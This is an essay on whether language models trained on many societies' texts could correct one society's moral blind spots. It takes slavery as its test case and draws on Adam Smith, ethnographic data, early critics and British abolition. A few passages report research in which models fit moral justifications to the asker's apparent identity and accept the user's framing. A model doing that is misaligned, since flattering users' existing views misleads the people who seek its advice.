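# Outside opinion and many societies' texts as checks on a society's moral blind spots

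## What an outside check is, and how a model could carry one

A society can treat a grave wrong as normal, and people elsewhere sometimes recognise the wrong first. In 1850 slavery was lawful in South Carolina and most of the state's white leaders defended it, though Britain, Haiti and Mexico had already abolished it. Suppose someone in Charleston had built a language model that year, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next and can then answer questions. The builder would have trained it on local newspapers, sermons and law reports, along with whatever British, Haitian and Mexican writing the city held. Would the foreign writing have led the model to call American slavery unjust?

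Companies now train language models on text from many societies, and people ask those models for moral advice. If present societies, like past ones, treat some grave wrong as normal, a model trained on text from all of them might give advice that corrects for the errors of any one. It might also repeat the errors of whichever society supplied most of the text, or of the company that finished the training.

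### Blind spots and outside vantage points

A blind spot is a serious moral error that most people with influence in a society do not recognise as one. The English slave trader John Newton had one. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it in horror only later in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

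Adam Smith noted in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that almost all the Greek states allowed parents to abandon newborn children to hunger or wild beasts. He supposed that the practice began in times of extreme poverty, when a parent might have had no choice, and that custom kept it going after the Greeks grew richer and lost that excuse. By then philosophers were defending it as useful to the public. Aristotle thought magistrates should often encourage it, and Smith found no disapproval of it in Plato. If Smith was right, learning and skill in argument did not correct the error and even produced better defences of it, which is a reason not to expect that a clever model trained only on Athenian texts would have done better.

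The definition includes the words "with influence" because the people who suffer a wrong usually need no one to point it out. *Ablaze* (2022), an essay on attacks on antislavery mail in South Carolina, makes this point about the enslaved people of Pendleton, in the north-west of the state. In the 1840s a woman named Sylvia hid in a barn near the town for eleven weeks, and a court sentenced Harry, the enslaved man who sheltered her, to fifty-seven lashes. The risks they took make their view of slavery plain enough, though the archive holds no direct record of it in their words.

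There is a separate dispute about whether the influential people were to blame for not seeing. Paul Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, replies to the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who denies that a culture can make its members unable to know that an act is wrong. She argues that the usual evidence for such inability may show only that people chose to stay ignorant. The dispute matters here because an outside opinion can inform someone who has never met the objection, but someone who prefers not to know will avoid or suppress it.

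An outside vantage point is the position of someone whose moral views were formed outside the society being judged. In Smith's example, Europeans were astonished that some North American peoples tied boards around their infants' heads to make them square, but did not reflect that European women had spent most of a century squeezing their own bodies into a similar shape, despite the diseases this caused. Their distance from the foreign custom made it look strange to them but did not help them see the strangeness of their own.

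Smith also wrote of an "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded onlooker whose reactions serve as a standard for conduct. Fraser (2014), in *Distant voices*, reports that for the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, this spectator brings opinions from far away into a society's deliberations and so guards against parochialism. Fraser accepts that the idea is important but finds Sen ambivalent between essentialism and cultural relativism. Relativism is a problem for any outside check, because if an act is wrong only by the standards of the society where it happens, a foreigner who objects is only reporting a difference in custom. The check makes sense only if a whole society can be mistaken. Even then, foreign disagreement is a reason to look again rather than proof of error, since the foreigner may be the one who is mistaken.

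### Contemporary outsiders and later judges

Contemporary outsiders and later judges both stand outside a society, but they provide different evidence. A contemporary outsider is a person or text from another society at the time of the practice, such as a Mexican newspaper of 1850 that attacked slavery in Texas. A later judge is a person or text from after the practice was abandoned, such as an American school textbook of 1950. Smith was a later judge of Athenian infanticide and a contemporary outsider to the head-shaping he had read about.

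Later judges of a practice have advantages that no one had at the time. The dispute is over, the practice's defenders have lost their money and their offices, and schools teach the verdict to children. These advantages don't make the verdict wrong, but an error that societies still make has no later judges yet, so anyone who wants to find it now can consult only contemporaries.

A present-day model's condemnation of slavery shows little about whether outside texts can correct a society's blind spot, because its training text includes some 150 years of histories, court rulings and schoolbooks written after American abolition. The condemnation could come entirely from those later texts. The model's answer would look the same whether British or Haitian writing of the 1840s contributed a great deal or nothing.

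Telling a modern model to ignore what came later does not solve the problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested whether models could imitate the prose of an earlier period. Showing a model examples of period text was generally ineffective. Further training on a few hundred examples produced a fairly good imitation, but human readers could still tell it from real period prose. The test measured style, not moral opinion, so the evidence is indirect, but it gives no reason to think hindsight is easy to remove. A cleaner test needs a model that was not trained on any later text, and researchers have recently begun to build such models.

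Whether a critic counts as an outsider also depends on which society is being judged. The antislavery pamphlets that reached South Carolina by mail came from the northern states. Their writers were contemporary outsiders to the slaveholding South, but domestic dissenters if the society being judged is the United States.

### How a model comes to give a verdict

A model's training has two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict words from a body of text called its training corpus. It takes a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next word, compares these probabilities with the word the author wrote, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that the probability of a continuation therefore implicitly depends on the values that guided the people who wrote the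 texts.

Much of this influence comes from text that makes no moral argument. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that the assumptions in a culture's metaphors and common expressions enter a model's learned representations whether or not anyone intended it. In the Charleston corpus, much of the influence would have come from advertisements. On 27 October 1843, the *Pendleton Messenger* carried a sheriff's notice offering Lenah and Jack, with their children, for sale to pay off their enslaver's debts. The notice was written on the assumption that people can be property, and a program that learned to predict such notices would have learned to continue them on the same assumption.

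After this stage the model has no single opinion. It can continue a planter's speech or an abolitionist's letter in the writer's own terms. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) treats this as a strength, arguing that the model retains the history and disagreements behind a value such as fairness, and so grasps morality "in concept". The argument is philosophical, not experimental. A weaker claim has some empirical support, since research reviewed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that investigators can identify moral categories in a model's internal activity even though no one had explicitly trained it on morality.

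The second stage is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant and shapes which views it expresses. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to score answers as those people would, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best solution to this problem:

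new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how weak the penalty is. In an invented example, the Charleston model, after reading its corpus, defends slavery in 60 percent of its answers and condemns it in 40 percent. Slaveholders then rate the answers, and each defence earns a reward 3 higher than each condemnation, with β equal to 1. The odds in favour of a defence rise by a factor of about 20, and condemnation falls to about 3 percent of answers. If London abolitionists rated the answers with the same strength of preference, condemnation would rise to about 93 percent. The corpus is the same in both cases. It still matters, because an answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero whatever the raters prefer, but the raters can largely decide which of the views in the corpus prevails.

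This is why describing a moral view differs from endorsing it. A model might accurately describe the British case against slavery on request, yet still answer that slavery is just when someone simply asks whether it is. Dierking and her co-authors measured the two separately. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that expressed opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. As they trained models toward one side, they tested which answer the model gave when the question named no perspective, whether it could answer from either side when instructed, and whether it could recognise which side each answer expressed.

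The models' unprompted answers moved to the trained side almost at once on nearly all of the test questions. As training went on, the models also became worse at recognising the opposing answer and at giving it when instructed. Dierking and colleagues then gave one model, Llama-3.1, a little extra training in recognition alone. Its ability to recognise the opposing answer and its ability to give it when instructed both rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the model largely kept its trained default. So a model can regain the ability to describe a view well without giving that view as its own verdict. The training was deliberately one-sided, and both answers to each question were reasonable, so the result does not carry over directly to commercial models or to a question like slavery. But it suggests that Charleston's raters could have damaged the model's account of the British case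 as well as its verdict.

The opposite risk is that a fluent moral argument is mistaken for a verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments. The model became more decisive and its verdicts more stable. It also learned to argue for any of five assigned ethical frameworks in the same confident tone, accepted the user's framing more often, and did worse on a test that matches fables to their morals. *Tracing Moral Foundations* reviews other research in which models fitted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. The Charleston model might then have told a planter and a Quaker what each already believed. It seems reasonable to count a view as the model's own verdict only if the model gives it when nobody has specified a perspective, and gives it to both the planter and the Quaker.

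### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that a model could carry an outside check runs as follows:

1. Societies err in different places, so a blind spot in one is often visible from another.
2. The texts of the societies that do not make the error are in the training corpus.
3. Training gives those texts weight in the model's own verdicts.
4. The model therefore has a reference point outside any one society.

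An error common to all or nearly all societies of a period is a shared blind spot, and a wider corpus would only repeat it. Acceptance of slavery may have been one for most of history. In an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argued that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but that no enduring moral campaign against it existed before the British one of the 1700s. If he is right, agreement among later abolitionist countries is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them may have taken the view from a single source. The weight of such agreement depends on the societies' independence, the degree to which they reached their views without copying one another or being misled by the same cause.

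Texts may also be missing because people destroyed them, as happened in South Carolina. On the night of 29 July 1835 the steamship *Columbia* brought bags of antislavery pamphlets to Charleston, and local men broke into the post office and took them, according to Time magazine. They burned the pamphlets, and in 1849 a crowd in Pendleton burned thirty-eight more. *Ablaze* adds that possession of such tracts could carry a death sentence. These were northern American texts, so the burnings do not show how much British or Haitian writing reached the state, but a builder who collected a corpus in Charleston in 1850 would have collected what the vigilance committees had left. A corpus can also be narrow because most of it is in one language. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gathered historical text from nine centuries to study moral change, and each of its sources was between about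 90 and 100 percent English. Such a collection would contain little Haitian French or Mexican Spanish. Pock and colleagues acknowledge that cultures that pass on their morals by speech are absent from text altogether.

Texts that survive can still fail to influence the model's verdict. Some would have reached the Charleston corpus only as quotations in hostile newspapers, which printed passages from an antislavery tract to denounce its author. Others would have carried mixed lessons. One sentence in Smith's book calls European slave masters the refuse of the jails, but the same chapter treats the Africans they enslaved as savages. A model can also learn to predict both sides of a disagreement without settling it. William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder, read abolitionist arguments in the 1830s, found that he could not fully answer them, and eventually freed most of the people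 he held. A model trained on the same pamphlets would get better at predicting what abolitionists write, but could still defend slavery to anyone in Charleston who asked. Post-training might change its answers further, though not necessarily for the better. Qiu and colleagues warn that the human ratings used at this stage contain the blind spots of the raters' time.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires a standard for choosing among many societies' opinions, and a mixture of those opinions does not by itself provide one. A corpus that covered both peoples in Smith's example would contain the European objection to shaping infants' heads and perhaps some foreign objection to European corsets. A model might combine these objections and condemn both practices. But the corpus would also contain each people's approval of its own custom, and a model could just as easily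 use that approval to excuse both.

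## Before 1772: slavery accepted almost everywhere

The two peoples in Smith's example of shaped heads and corsets could at least have objected to each other's customs. Slavery seldom met with objections from other societies before the late eighteenth century. In 1450, a merchant in Venice, a judge in an Ottoman town and an official in Korea could each have seen slavery both at home and abroad. Smith told his students at Glasgow in the 1760s that slavery was still almost universal, with only a small part of western Europe free of it.

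### How many societies held slaves

The *Ethnographic Atlas*, which the American anthropologist George Murdock compiled in the 1960s, codes more than a thousand societies on traits such as marriage, farming and slavery. An online edition of its slavery code, D-PLACE's *Slavery*, has entries for 1,121 societies. Slavery was absent or nearly so in 546 of them, and the other 575, about 51 percent, had some form of it. The children of slaves inherited the status in 227 of those societies and did not in 131, while in 217 this is unclear from the sources. The code treats slavery separately from class and caste, so a society with a despised caste but no slaves is coded as having no slavery. D-PLACE also lists 282 societies that held slaves when observers described them, 303 that had done so only earlier, and 535 that never had.

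So if every society counts once, it is false that nearly all of them held slaves. But the Atlas gives a band of a few hundred foragers the same weight as an empire of millions, and foragers rarely held slaves. The pattern is clearer in a smaller dataset of 186 societies. Murdock and White's *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* presents it as a representative selection of the world's known and well-described cultures, each described as one community at one date. They kept it small partly because neighbours borrow customs, so a list of every known society counts some customs many times.

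In *Slavery and Social Death*, the sociologist Orlando Patterson (1982) identified slavery in 71 of the 186 societies in the sample, or 38 percent. The Czech archaeologists Hrnčíř and Květina later compared his list with the societies' other traits in *Archeologické poznání otroctví*. None of the 18 societies that lived by gathering, or by hunting on foot or at sea, held slaves. Slavery was present in 14 of the 19 that farmed shifting plots with metal hoes, and in 16 of the 29 with the most layers of government. Patterson wrote that every region on earth has had slavery at some time, though he identified it in fewer than half of the sampled societies.

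These figures describe practice, and the Atlas does not record what people thought of slavery. A foraging band without slaves may never have considered whether slavery was wrong. In north-western Europe, societies with few slaves at home still accepted slavery elsewhere. Hrnčíř and Květina note that by 1500 slavery had largely disappeared within England, France, the Netherlands and Germany, but merchants from the region kept trading in slaves elsewhere. Around 1800 the British and the French prided themselves on being free peoples while slavery remained legal in their colonies.

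Slavery was more common among societies that often dealt with foreigners. Of 45 such societies, 23 held slaves, compared with one of the 14 that rarely or never had contact with outsiders. Contact here includes war and trade, which supplied captives and buyers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of foreign opinion. But it does count against the idea that meeting other peoples was enough to make people doubt slavery.

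Copying explains some of slavery's spread, but probably not all of it. In *Atlantic Slave Trading and World History*, Eltis (2024) finds that slave trading was widespread in both the Old World and the New before Columbus, after a very long separation. Peoples on both sides of the Atlantic fought wars and took captives, and Hrnčíř and Květina found slavery in 27 of 49 societies that fought almost constantly, compared with 9 of 46 where war was rare or absent. Societies could have taken up slavery independently because they had the same opportunity and were tempted by it.

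### The law of all peoples

Roman lawyers made this wide agreement part of their definition of slavery. The *Institutes*, a textbook for law students that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, distinguishes the civil law of a particular state from the law of nations and natural law. All peoples observe the law of nations, which covers such things as buying, selling and hiring. It agrees with natural law on most subjects but conflicts with it on slavery. The *Institutes* defines slavery as an institution of the law of nations that makes one man the property of another, "contrary to natural right".

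Fordham University's translation, *Book I. Of Persons*, traces captivity and slavery to war and says they went against the law of nature, under which everyone is originally born free. The jurist Ulpian reasoned similarly about manumission, the freeing of a slave. In a passage reprinted in *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law*, he argued that manumission did not exist under natural law because slavery did not.

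The definition's claim that all peoples have slavery is about foreigners, and a Roman could have tested it by asking them. Its claim that slavery is contrary to nature depends on how human beings begin life, so it would stand even if every foreigner approved of slavery. A student who took the agreement of nations as proof of justice would have approved of slavery, even though the same sentence of his textbook contained a reason to doubt it.

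It is unclear how strongly the jurists meant to condemn slavery. They drew no practical conclusion, and the *Institutes* goes on to explain how people become slaves. Ulpian elsewhere described natural law as what nature teaches all animals, and in that sense "contrary to nature" may mean little more than "not how things began". No jurist thought it wrong to keep cattle, though cattle were once wild. Ulpian's often-quoted remark that all men are equal under natural law probably comes from a dispute over a debt. A slave had paid money he owed and, once freed, tried to get it back. He failed because natural law bound him to pay like anyone else.

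The formula was still in use in about 1265, when the Castilian law code, the *Siete Partidas*, praised liberty as natural and then regulated slavery, with no sign that its compilers found the two hard to reconcile. Roman, Byzantine and Castilian law all drew on one textbook, so they count as one endorsement of slavery rather than three.

### The few who objected

Some people did say plainly that slavery was unjust. The earliest critics in the Greek record are known mainly from Aristotle's reply to them in Book I of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC. He reports the view that only law, not nature, makes one man a slave and another free, and that a master's rule is unjust because it rests on force. Other critics, trained in law, attacked the convention that captives belong to the victor. They found it monstrous that someone should own another person merely by being stronger.

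Aristotle answered critics of slavery by arguing that some people cannot deliberate for themselves and are better off with a master. He conceded to the lawyers among them that war also enslaves people who are not like this. He named none of these critics, and no work of theirs on the subject survives whole. The orator Alcidamas said that god left everyone free and nature made no one a slave, and this sentence survives because a later commentator copied it into notes on Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. The objection was familiar enough for Aristotle to think it needed an answer, but no Greek city is known to have given up slavery because of it.

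Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in what is now central Turkey, went further in a sermon of about 380, the fourth of his homilies on Ecclesiastes. He was preaching on a verse in which the speaker boasts of having bought slaves. Gregory argued that God gave human beings authority over the earth and the animals but made them free in relation to each other, so a buyer of people overrules God. Even God, he said, does not enslave what is free, since he released humanity from slavery to sin. Gregory also argued that no seller could set a price on a human being, who carries the image of God and a claim to rule the whole earth. He added that master and slave still have the same pains and pleasures after the sale, and die the same death.

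Gregory attacked slave ownership itself, while other preachers of the time urged masters to be kind. He did not call for a change in the law, and scholars disagree about whether his main target was the institution or the pride of the owners. The sermon had little visible effect. Some decades earlier, a church council at Gangra, also in Asia Minor, had condemned anyone who used religion to teach slaves to leave their masters. No later council sided with Gregory against that ruling, and churches continued to own slaves.

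In April 1688 four settlers at Germantown, near Philadelphia, signed a protest to their fellow Quakers, some of whom held slaves. They began with a fear common among people who crossed the sea, that Turkish ships would capture them and sell them into slavery, and asked how what Christians did to Africans was any better. They argued that people should treat others as they wish to be treated, whatever their descent or colour, and that a man who buys a stolen person is no better than the thief. They objected that sales parted husbands from wives, and asked whether the enslaved had as much right to fight for their freedom as the owners had to keep them in bondage. They also warned that people in Europe would be shocked to hear that Quakers handled men like cattle.

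That warning is an early appeal to outside opinion. The four men could make it from experience and see Pennsylvania as outsiders, because they had arrived within the previous five years or so from German-speaking lands with almost no slaves. Their local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting at Burlington. The Quakers there declined to judge it, saying it concerned so many other places. The paper was then forgotten until 1844. Philadelphia's Quakers did not ban their members from owning slaves until 1776, after other people had made the argument again.

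Of these objections, only the Germantown protest owed much to a view from abroad. Gregory and the Greek critics argued from ideas their own societies already respected, such as the contrast between nature and convention, or the belief that God made humans in his image. The practice of other places also worked against the Germantown protest, because the Burlington meeting declined to judge it on the grounds that slavery was so widespread.

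### Who wrote, and what survived

Most surviving texts from slaveholding societies come from people who owned slaves or lived comfortably among those who did. Patterson observes that Plato, Aristotle and the great Roman jurists not only took slavery for granted but insisted that their way of life needed it. He finds this logically consistent, because he thinks the experience of slavery is what made people, including masters, prize freedom. He is therefore not surprised that eloquent defenders of liberty such as Thomas Jefferson owned slaves. If he is right, learned authors were unlikely to criticize slavery, because the freedom they praised depended on it. Smith similarly told his students that a republic would hardly ever abolish slavery, because its lawmakers would be slave owners.

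Enslaved people left very little behind. Hrnčíř and Květina cite an estimate that more than a hundred million slaves may have lived under Rome in all of its history, yet archaeologists have identified only about 400 shackles from all of Europe between the late Iron Age and 1500. A few former slaves did enter the written record, including the philosopher Epictetus. He told an angry master that his slaves were his brothers and that the law of purchase was a law of the dead, but his main advice to anyone in chains was to become free in mind.

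To see how much this can distort a count, suppose that 10% of a society's people own slaves, 60% are free but own none, and 30% are enslaved.

| Group | Share of people | Share of texts | Share who approve of slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Free, own no slaves | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Enslaved | 30% | 0% | 5% |

Approval is about 53 percent among the people but about 93 percent among the texts. If a reader adds the texts of twenty more societies with the same make-up, the figure stays at 93 percent because the new texts leave out the same people, and the wrong figure looks more reliable because it rests on more texts.

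The table may overstate how many of the enslaved opposed slavery. A person can hate being a slave without objecting to slavery, and Patterson notes that in the plantation colonies of the British and French Caribbean, freed people were notoriously among the cruellest masters. But even if 40 percent of the enslaved in the example approved of slavery in general, approval among the people would rise only to about 64 percent, still far below approval among the texts.

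Whole societies are also missing from the written record. In the sample that Hrnčíř and Květina used, 115 societies had no slaves, and 97 of those had no writing of their own or hardly any written records. That leaves 18 with texts to consult, and some of these count as having no slaves only because Murdock and White picked a late date for them, such as 1932 for the Irish.

### Smith's spectator

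In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith proposed that we judge our own conduct by seeing it, as far as we can, through other people's eyes. He argued that someone who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than his own face, because he would lack the mirror that society provides. *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism* (Richardson 2021) describes how this method develops. Children first learn that their parents and playmates judge them, and try to see themselves as those people do. They soon find that real onlookers show favouritism and get the facts wrong, so they imagine a fair and well-informed spectator instead. To judge an action, this spectator enters into the feelings of the person who acts and of the people affected. If the motives seem improper and the victims' resentment seems justified, the action deserves blame.

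The imagined spectator is a weak check because it learned its standards from real people. The political theorist David Golemboski, whom Richardson discusses, argues that in a society that accepts slavery, a spectator that applied the usual norms impartially would tell slaves to obey their masters. The philosopher Samuel Fleischacker thinks the spectator can do somewhat more, because it can reject a norm that rests on false information or on favour to one group. He thinks that Americans who knew more about Africans, and seriously imagined being in their place, might have given up some of their contempt, but he doubts that information alone would often be enough.

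Richardson himself answers that people also learn from outsiders, whose different standards can correct the spectator. Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen’s account*, distinguish the imagined judge, whom Smith called the "man within", from actual onlookers, the "man without", and argue that the spectators in Sen's theory of justice are closer to the latter. Before the late eighteenth century, though, most foreign onlookers whose opinions a European could read approved of slavery, so meeting them would have reinforced the spectator's error. Smith saw that distance could be a difficulty as well as an advantage, and wrote in the 1790 edition that only neutral nations can judge impartially between two countries, but that they are so far away that they are almost out of sight.

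Smith's discussion of infanticide relies on common feeling rather than foreign opinion. He asked what anyone would feel on seeing someone hurt an infant, whose helplessness moves even an enemy to pity. He argued that custom can lead people to excuse a particular practice, however horrible, but cannot corrupt their conduct in general, because no society could last if its members usually behaved that way. This suggests that a Greek could have tested the abandonment of infants without consulting foreigners, by comparing it with how Greeks otherwise expected people to treat infants.

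With slavery, unlike with Greek infanticide, Smith was judging his own time. In the passage where he calls the masters the refuse of Europe's jails, he also credits African captives with a greatness of mind that their owners could hardly conceive. This follows his method, because he takes seriously how the enslaved person feels and what he thinks of his master. But Smith compares their characters there without arguing that no one may own another person, and he told his students that slavery would probably never disappear everywhere, because people love to dominate.

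### A poll of the world's texts in 1700

Suppose a reader in London in 1700 could consult every existing text, in every language, on whether one person may own another. The overwhelming majority would accept slavery. Roman law treats slavery as a practice that all nations allow. Leviticus lets the Israelites buy slaves from the peoples around them. The Quran permits slavery but encourages masters to free their slaves, the Hindu *Laws of Manu* lists the ways a person becomes a slave, and the legal code of Qing China sets different penalties for slave and free offenders. The reader would find opposition in Gregory's sermon, the Germantown paper, some scattered Greek sentences and the work of a few more recent critics.

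A careful reader could improve the count by treating the descendants of Roman law as one source and discounting authors who owned slaves. This would shrink the majority that accepted slavery but not produce a majority against it, because the people whose opinions might have changed the result had mostly written nothing. Condorcet's jury theorem, a later result about majorities, would not help either, since it assumes that each judge is right more often than not. A reader before 1772 would also be counting before slavery's final defeat as an idea, which Eltis and Engerman, in *Dependence, Servility, and Coerced Labor in Time and Space*, date to perhaps the first half of the nineteenth century.

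One of those critics, the French jurist Jean Bodin, explained in 1576 why such a count proves little. He considered the argument that slavery must be natural because it was so old and widespread, and replied that nearly every people had also practised human sacrifice and thought it pious.

The same texts would have been more useful to the reader as a record of complaints. Christian authors denounced the Muslim raiders who carried off coastal villagers, and Muslims had the same complaint about Christians. According to Hrnčíř and Květina, one crusading order, the Knights of Saint Stephen, seized about 20,000 people between 1568 and 1688, with the church's blessing. Hardly any of these authors thought foreigners had a right to enslave the author's own people. Together, their complaints cover almost everyone, but the reader would still have needed a principle to combine them, such as the rule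 that what is wrong when done to us is wrong when we do it. The Germantown settlers supplied that rule when they compared the Turkish ships with their own. The minutes of the Burlington meeting give no reason to think the comparison was mistaken.

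## 1772 to 1865: British abolition and its American readers

In late 1771 slave-catchers in London seized James Somerset, an enslaved man who had escaped, and locked him aboard a ship bound for Jamaica. His owner, a colonial customs official named Charles Stewart, wanted him sold there. Somerset's friends went to the Court of King's Bench. On 22 June 1772 its chief justice, Lord Mansfield, ruled that English law gave a master no power to carry a man out of the country by force, and Somerset went free.

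The ruling was narrower than many people in Britain and America thought. They took it to mean that any slave who reached England became free, and some historians still describe it that way. The chapter *Networks* describes it only as a limit on masters' ability to take Africans out of Britain against their will. The ruling freed nobody in the colonies, where nearly everyone enslaved under British rule lived. Still, Mansfield had treated slavery as so odious that only a specific law could support it, and opponents of slavery quoted him for decades.

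### Who abolished slavery, and when

| Date | Place | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1777 | Vermont | The constitution bans adult slavery (Vermont joins the United States in 1791) |
| March 1780 | Pennsylvania | Children born to enslaved mothers from now on go free at 28 |
| 1781–83 | Massachusetts | Courts find slavery incompatible with the state constitution |
| 1791–1804 | Haiti | Enslaved people rise in 1791, win emancipation in 1793 and found an independent state in 1804 |
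| 1807 | Britain | Parliament bans the slave trade from 1 May |
| January 1808 | United States | A ban on importing slaves takes effect |
| September 1829 | Mexico | The president decrees abolition but soon exempts Texas; a general law follows in 1837 |
| August 1833 | British Empire | Parliament votes to end slavery in most colonies from August 1834; forced "apprenticeship" lasts until 1838 |
| December 1865 | United States | The states ratify the Thirteenth Amendment |

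Several American states acted against slavery well before Britain ended it in most of its empire. People often say that Britain saw the wrong first because it acted some thirty years before the United States did as a nation. Vermont acted 56 years before the British Act. In Massachusetts, Elizabeth Freeman sued her owner in 1781 and won, because the new state constitution declared all men free and equal. By 1804 every state north of Delaware and Maryland had ended slavery or passed a law to end it gradually, though some people in New York remained enslaved until 1827. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls Britain the first state to emancipate its own slaves, but Haiti and Mexico both have earlier claims.

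The 1833 Act also paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Officials expected the payment to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years. Kaufmann and Pape report that most abolitionists opposed it because they believed nobody could legitimately own a person. The payment was approved because most members of Parliament came from the upper classes and did not want to set a precedent against property rights. So Parliament still treated enslaved people as their owners' property even as it abolished slavery.

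### Benezet and his British readers

Britain and the northern states did not form their views on slavery independently. Anthony Benezet was born in France to a Protestant family, grew up partly in London and became a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, where he taught Black children. From the 1760s he published pamphlets describing West African societies and what the slave trade did to them. The English campaigner Granville Sharp, who later helped Somerset, used one of these pamphlets in his first legal fight against slavery in 1767, according to Quakers in the World's *Anthony Benezet*. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, drew the first half of his 1774 antislavery tract from Benezet's *Some Historical Account of Guinea*. Sharp and Wesley both corresponded with Benezet and distributed his work in England, according to the biographical page *Anthony Benezet (1713-1784)*.

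Thomas Clarkson, who did more than anyone to collect evidence against the British slave trade, came to the subject through a Cambridge essay competition in 1785. His winning essay drew heavily on the same book by Benezet, according to the Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Campaigning against Slavery*. Anyone who counted Benezet, Wesley and Clarkson as three separate witnesses against slavery would therefore have counted much of Benezet's material three times. Benezet's own pamphlet of 1762 quoted two Scottish writers, the philosopher Francis Hutcheson and the lawyer George Wallace, so some of what English readers learned from Philadelphia had originally come from Scotland.

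Scholars disagree about how much Benezet influenced British abolition. The abstract of *Anthony Benezet: True Champion of the Slave* calls him the greatest eighteenth-century influence toward ending British slavery. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that American Quakers distributed books in England and helped start the petitions to Parliament in 1783, but they judge the American influence minor even at the beginning and absent from the later political victories. Both views could be largely right, since Benezet may have supplied many of the campaigners' facts and arguments, but his influence may not explain why Parliament acted on them in 1807, 23 years after his death.

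Haiti is a better example of independent judgement. The people who rose there in 1791 knew slavery from living under it and did not need pamphlets from Philadelphia to condemn it. But in 1816 Haiti's president, Alexandre Pétion, gave Simón Bolívar arms and ships for the war against Spain in return for a promise to free slaves, so later South American laws against slavery are not fully independent of Haiti's.

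Britain used bribes, threats and naval force to obtain many of the signatures on treaties against slavery. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes a growing international consensus against slavery, especially from the mid-1840s, with treaties that reached from Europe to the Americas, the Arab world and Africa. Spain and Portugal both agreed in 1817 to end or restrict their slave trades, but their ships kept carrying captives. A reader in 1850 who took each treaty as another nation's considered opinion would have greatly overestimated how many nations had independently concluded that slavery was wrong.

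### Why Britain turned against slavery

If British opinion turned against slavery only because slavery was no longer profitable, the change would be poor evidence that slavery was wrong. The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams made the best-known case for an economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped to finance British industry, that the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and that manufacturers who wanted free trade then had no reason to support a protected colonial sugar business. In his account, humanitarians were sincere but succeeded when they did because their cause suited the new economy.

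The American historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were not declining when Parliament acted. British ships carried 52 percent of the people transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The damage came in the 35 years after the ban, when sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape, who report these figures, consider Williams's decline thesis discredited.

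Drescher's evidence against an economic explanation is strongest for the 1807 ban. By 1833 the colonies were weaker and had between 12 and 19 firm supporters in the House of Commons, down from at least 35 in the mid-1820s. Their decline may have made emancipation easier to pass, even if the ban had caused part of that decline. The sugar figures also do not settle Williams's separate claim that slavery helped to pay for industrialisation.

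The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that no enduring campaign against slavery preceded the British one. His book *Moral Capital* (2006) focuses more on the campaign's timing than on profit. Many people in Britain disliked slavery before the 1780s, but hardly any tried to end it. Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this by making slavery a matter of reputation. British writers mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and Americans answered that British merchants had brought the slaves. Neither side was mainly trying to help enslaved people. But after Britain lost the war, campaigning against the slave trade let Britons show that their empire still deserved respect. If Brown is right, a rival's criticism helped turn Britain against the slave trade, even though much of that criticism was self-serving.

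Kaufmann and Pape argue that the main causes were religion and domestic politics. The movement's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. For them, ending slavery was part of a programme to reform England. Many believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and some read the loss of America in 1783 as the start of that punishment. Dissenters also resented the established church, which limited their rights at home and which they associated with the planters who persecuted their missionaries in the Caribbean.

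Dissenters were never close to a majority, and their three largest groups made up only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807. But they were good at organising. In 1791–92 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade with about 390,000 signatures, and in 1833 it received more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million, almost twice the number of voters. After the Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate. In close elections neither main party could risk losing them, so politicians who cared little about slavery supported abolition. Kaufmann and Pape call this bargain a "saintly logroll".

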